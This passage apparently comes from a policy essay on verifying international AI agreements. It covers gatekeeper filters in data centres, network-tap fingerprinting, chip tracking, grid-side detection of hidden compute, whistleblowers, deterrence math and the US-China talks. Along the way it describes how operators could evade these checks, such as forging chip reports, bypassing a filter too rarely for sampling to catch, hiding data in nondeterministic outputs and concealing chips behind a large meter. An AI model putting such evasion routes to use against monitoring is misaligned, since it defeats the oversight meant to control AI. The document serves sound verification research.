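A certified gate on a power grid doesn't limit what a company or state runs in its own data centres. If an agreement required gatekeepers there too, inspectors would have to check whether each declared data centre really runs its gatekeeper and whether anyone has undeclared computing power. Either check would be of little use without the other, because an operator could follow every rule at the declared site and run an ungated model somewhere else.

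### Evidence from a declared data centre

Baker and colleagues studied how rival states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Whatever the rule, much of the work lies in finding out which models, data and code ran on the chips, and a gatekeeper is part of that code. They describe six layers of evidence, three from equipment and three from people. Applied to a gatekeeper, the layers would work roughly like this:

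| Layer | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Software that doesn't match the approved gatekeeper | Forged reports, or a flaw that the supplier hid |
| Network taps | Answers that the declared model and gatekeeper wouldn't produce | Work whose results never cross a tapped cable |
| Sensors, such as power meters | More computation than the operator declared | A gatekeeper switched off during a declared job, which barely changes the power use |
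| Whistleblowers | An order to bypass the gatekeeper | A plan known only to a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Well-rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Suspicious messages, purchases or sites | A small and careful operation |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could be enough if states developed it fully. They expect cheaters could currently get around the three technical layers. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

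Network taps suit existing data centres because engineers could add them without replacing the AI chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design. Suppose an operator declares that every answer its model sends out passes through a particular filter. The check would go as follows:

1. A device on each cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a hash of every message and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
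2. The operator stores the messages themselves.
3. The inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the messages behind them. If the operator hands over an altered message, its hash won't match.
4. A separate computing cluster, which both sides trust, reruns the declared model and filter on the same requests. If it gets a different answer, the declared software probably didn't produce the original.

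The inspectors learn whether the answers match but never read them. The operator can check that the device isn't leaking secrets. An optical splitter diverts some of the light in the cable to the inspectors, so the operator can read everything they receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made.

The number of checks depends on how much cheating the inspectors want to catch, and hardly at all on the total traffic. If the operator misreports one message in 1,000, the chance that 3,200 random checks include at least one of them is

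$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 96\%$$

But if the operator bypasses the filter for one message in a billion, the same 3,200 checks will almost certainly miss it. Random checks can show that a gatekeeper was normally running, but not that it never let a dangerous action past.

The rerun is also imperfect because large models don't always give exactly the same answer twice. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. The taps make it hard to send a secret job's results out by cable, but they don't stop the job from running inside the building or someone from carrying the results out on a drive. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines taps with physical monitoring, a count of the computing resources used, and regular wiping of the chips' memory.

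### When the layers fail together

Combining layers helps because a cheater has to get past all of them. Suppose an operator bypasses its gatekeeper for a year, and each layer has the following chance of revealing the bypass. The figures are invented for illustration.

- Chip reports: 50%
- Network taps: 60%
- Power sensors: 40%
- Whistleblowers: 20%
- Interviews: 10%
- Intelligence: 30%

If the layers work independently, the chance that all six miss the violation is

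$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \approx 6\%$$

The inspectors would then catch the operator 94% of the time, although no single layer is better than 60%.

But the layers may share a weakness. The chip reports, taps and sensors could all depend on the same seals around the building, or send their data to the same trusted cluster. A state could also silence the whistleblowers and the interviewees at once by threatening the families of everyone who works in the building.

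| Assumption | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| All six layers are independent | 94% |
| There is a 20% chance that one flaw defeats all three technical layers | 85% |
| The operator has certainly found such a flaw | 50% |
| The operator has found the flaw and silenced its staff | 30% |

In the second case, better sensors would help only a little. Even if the technical layers always caught the violation when the shared flaw was absent, the inspectors would still miss it 10% of the time. They would gain more by removing the flaw, for example by using seals from two manufacturers.

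More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 2% of honest data centres each year, six independent layers will together flag about 11% of them each year. An agreement therefore needs a way to settle doubtful cases, such as a prompt visit, before anyone treats an alarm as proof.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors can't put taps on a data centre they don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for data centres. Developers can spread a training run over many sites, and secret sites are hard to find, but all advanced chips come from a few factories.

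*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the production of AI chips depends on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies could record every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

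If this tracking worked, the hidden stock would stop growing, and inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement, which is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a known company. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, though location checks could help with newer chips.

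### Finding hidden sites

Satellites can find large data centres without the host state's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has rooftop coolers like those of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If the owner is actively hiding it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

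Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers groups of 16 H100s, the largest that would escape registration under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. With its cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. In a sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load as steady as an AI site's, so a utility could pick out the suspicious ones.

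Utilities have detected hidden electricity use before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters, traced the difference, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

An operator could avoid this by putting the chips behind the meter of a factory that uses far more power. Inspectors would then have to visit sites that could be hiding the chips. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace-safety agency carries out each year.

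Spreading the chips over many sites makes each site harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose 100,000 buildings could hide a group of chips. If only one does, inspectors need to visit 95,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 do, about 3,000 random visits give the same chance of finding at least one, which would reveal the network but not every site in it.

Electricity records are more useful to a government policing its own companies than to a rival state. The utility usually answers to the government under suspicion, so foreign inspectors would need a right to the data and a way to check it. Parshall's analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

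A cheater is less likely to hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, training was interrupted about once every three hours, and engineers can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Others would also have a good chance of noticing the construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables.

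### Whistleblowers and spies

Whistleblowers can report cheating that satellites and meters can't detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in states that punish relatives.

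The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. As AI systems do more of the work of running data centres and doing research, a secret project will need fewer people, so this layer will probably get weaker.

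Intelligence agencies can combine reports from people with intercepted messages and financial records to look for cheating. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Researchers developed around half of the improvements behind two well-known language models with less computing power than that. An agreement could therefore make it hard to run a large ungated model in secret, but it couldn't prevent every small one.

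### How soon could this work?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. They judged what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
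| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One proposal for data centres is to add simple verification hardware at each site and build a shared data centre that both sides can inspect, where states could run checks without exposing secrets. Its proponents think this could work within a few years. Mobile devices used for sensitive purposes are much harder to check. A drone has no building for inspectors to visit, and an army won't readily let a rival examine the drone's software. A treaty that required gatekeepers might therefore cover the data centre that trains a weapon's AI but not the weapon itself.

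Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful in 2024, although most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG, the sealed second processor that checks an AI chip, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Meanwhile, states could immediately send people to count chips and install cameras. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated inspections as ready and controls built into the chips as far from ready, much as Ansari later did. It also rated shipment records and whistleblower programmes as ready.

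Two years after the first of those estimates, engineers have moved from reports to pilots. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration of their device. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect each other's code before using it. That could help with the shared data centre, where each side must be sure that the other's software won't copy its secrets.

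None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let operators switch the data centres back on. The same applies to gatekeepers, because inspectors can easily confirm that a building is using no power but need much better tools to confirm which program it is running.

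### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspection is the obvious model. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material, seals containers and installs cameras in civilian plants. AI chips suit this approach in some ways, because few factories make them and inspectors can count and seal them too.

Inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find a few particles that show the plant enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if the work ended long ago. Chips don't retain this kind of evidence. Once the operator clears the memory, a chip that spent last month running a model without its gatekeeper looks the same as one that ran it with the gatekeeper. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the computation is happening, or rely on records or witnesses afterward.

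A state can also copy a model in minutes, which it can't do with a kilogram of plutonium. Inspectors who find and seal one copy learn nothing about any others.

The history of nuclear agreements may be more useful than the methods. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow, Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal.

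States could begin in the same way, with limits they can check from outside. Barnett and colleagues argue that rivals could easily verify a halt in the production of advanced chips. But checking a rule that every model must run behind a gatekeeper requires access, as does checking a ban on underground tests.

### Why would an unwilling state join?

A state that expects an advantage from cheating will compare that advantage with the risk. Let $G$ be what it gains if it cheats undetected, $L$ what it loses if others catch it, and $p$ the chance that they do. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

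$$p > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

Suppose the gain from cheating is worth 8 and the loss from getting caught is only 2. Detection then has to be more than 80% likely to deter cheating. The six independent layers in the earlier example would deter this state, but not if it had defeated the technical ones. If the loss were 24, the break-even chance of detection would be 25%. But if leaders believed that an ungated superintelligence would give them lasting dominance, they might value the gain at 200, and the required chance would rise to 89% even with a loss of 24.

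**Mutual inspection** raises the chance of detecting cheating, and each side has a reason to accept it because it gets to inspect the other. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. It may still deter cheating, but there is little evidence that such inspections would work in a crisis.

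**Control of chip supply** makes getting caught more damaging. If the few companies that make advanced chips and chip-making machines sold only to states that accept inspections, a state that cheated would lose its supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production limits and export controls as part of such a system. The threat of losing supply would put strong pressure on a country that imports all its chips, but less on China, which is building its own industry and has more reason to do so each time foreign suppliers refuse to sell to it. Supply control can also make the leading state less willing to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and strong security, it might not need an agreement, at least for a while.

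**Hardware commitments** reduce the gain from cheating. An inspection shows what a data centre did up to the day of the visit, but the operator can change the software the next morning. A chip that will not run a model without its gatekeeper also gives other states some assurance about later use, because a cheat would have to break the hardware before gaining anything. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see this as the technology's main advantage for international agreements. A state might accept limits on its own chips if it could verify that its rival's chips had the same limits. In their model, such agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though the model uses simple payoffs and treats each state's choice as all or nothing.

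The states would also need hardware that neither suspects the other of sabotaging. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification and that every chip contain both. If the two processors disagree, the chip locks. Each bloc then has to trust only its own processor, and other countries can trust the pair unless the blocs collude. The duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. Either bloc could also lock the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose, so the states would have to agree in advance how to handle a lockout. All of this also depends on enclosures that a state can't break into.

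### The talks between the United States and China

No agreement on AI will work without the United States and China, and they have only begun to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

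The two presidents met again in Washington later that month. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the only concrete result on AI was a decision to continue the dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it would rely on each side to report its own accidents and would give neither a right to inspect.

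On 19 November, at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, so the two sides are still far from using chip supply as a reward for accepting inspections. By early December, neither government had announced a plan to inspect the other's data centres or to require gatekeepers in them.

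Researchers are preparing for a more serious negotiation. Five days after the summit, Chinese and Western experts published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what the two countries could and couldn't verify. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear talks to argue for starting the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. These experts could jointly test network taps on a few racks of chips, a modest project that wouldn't require either side to open a sensitive data centre.
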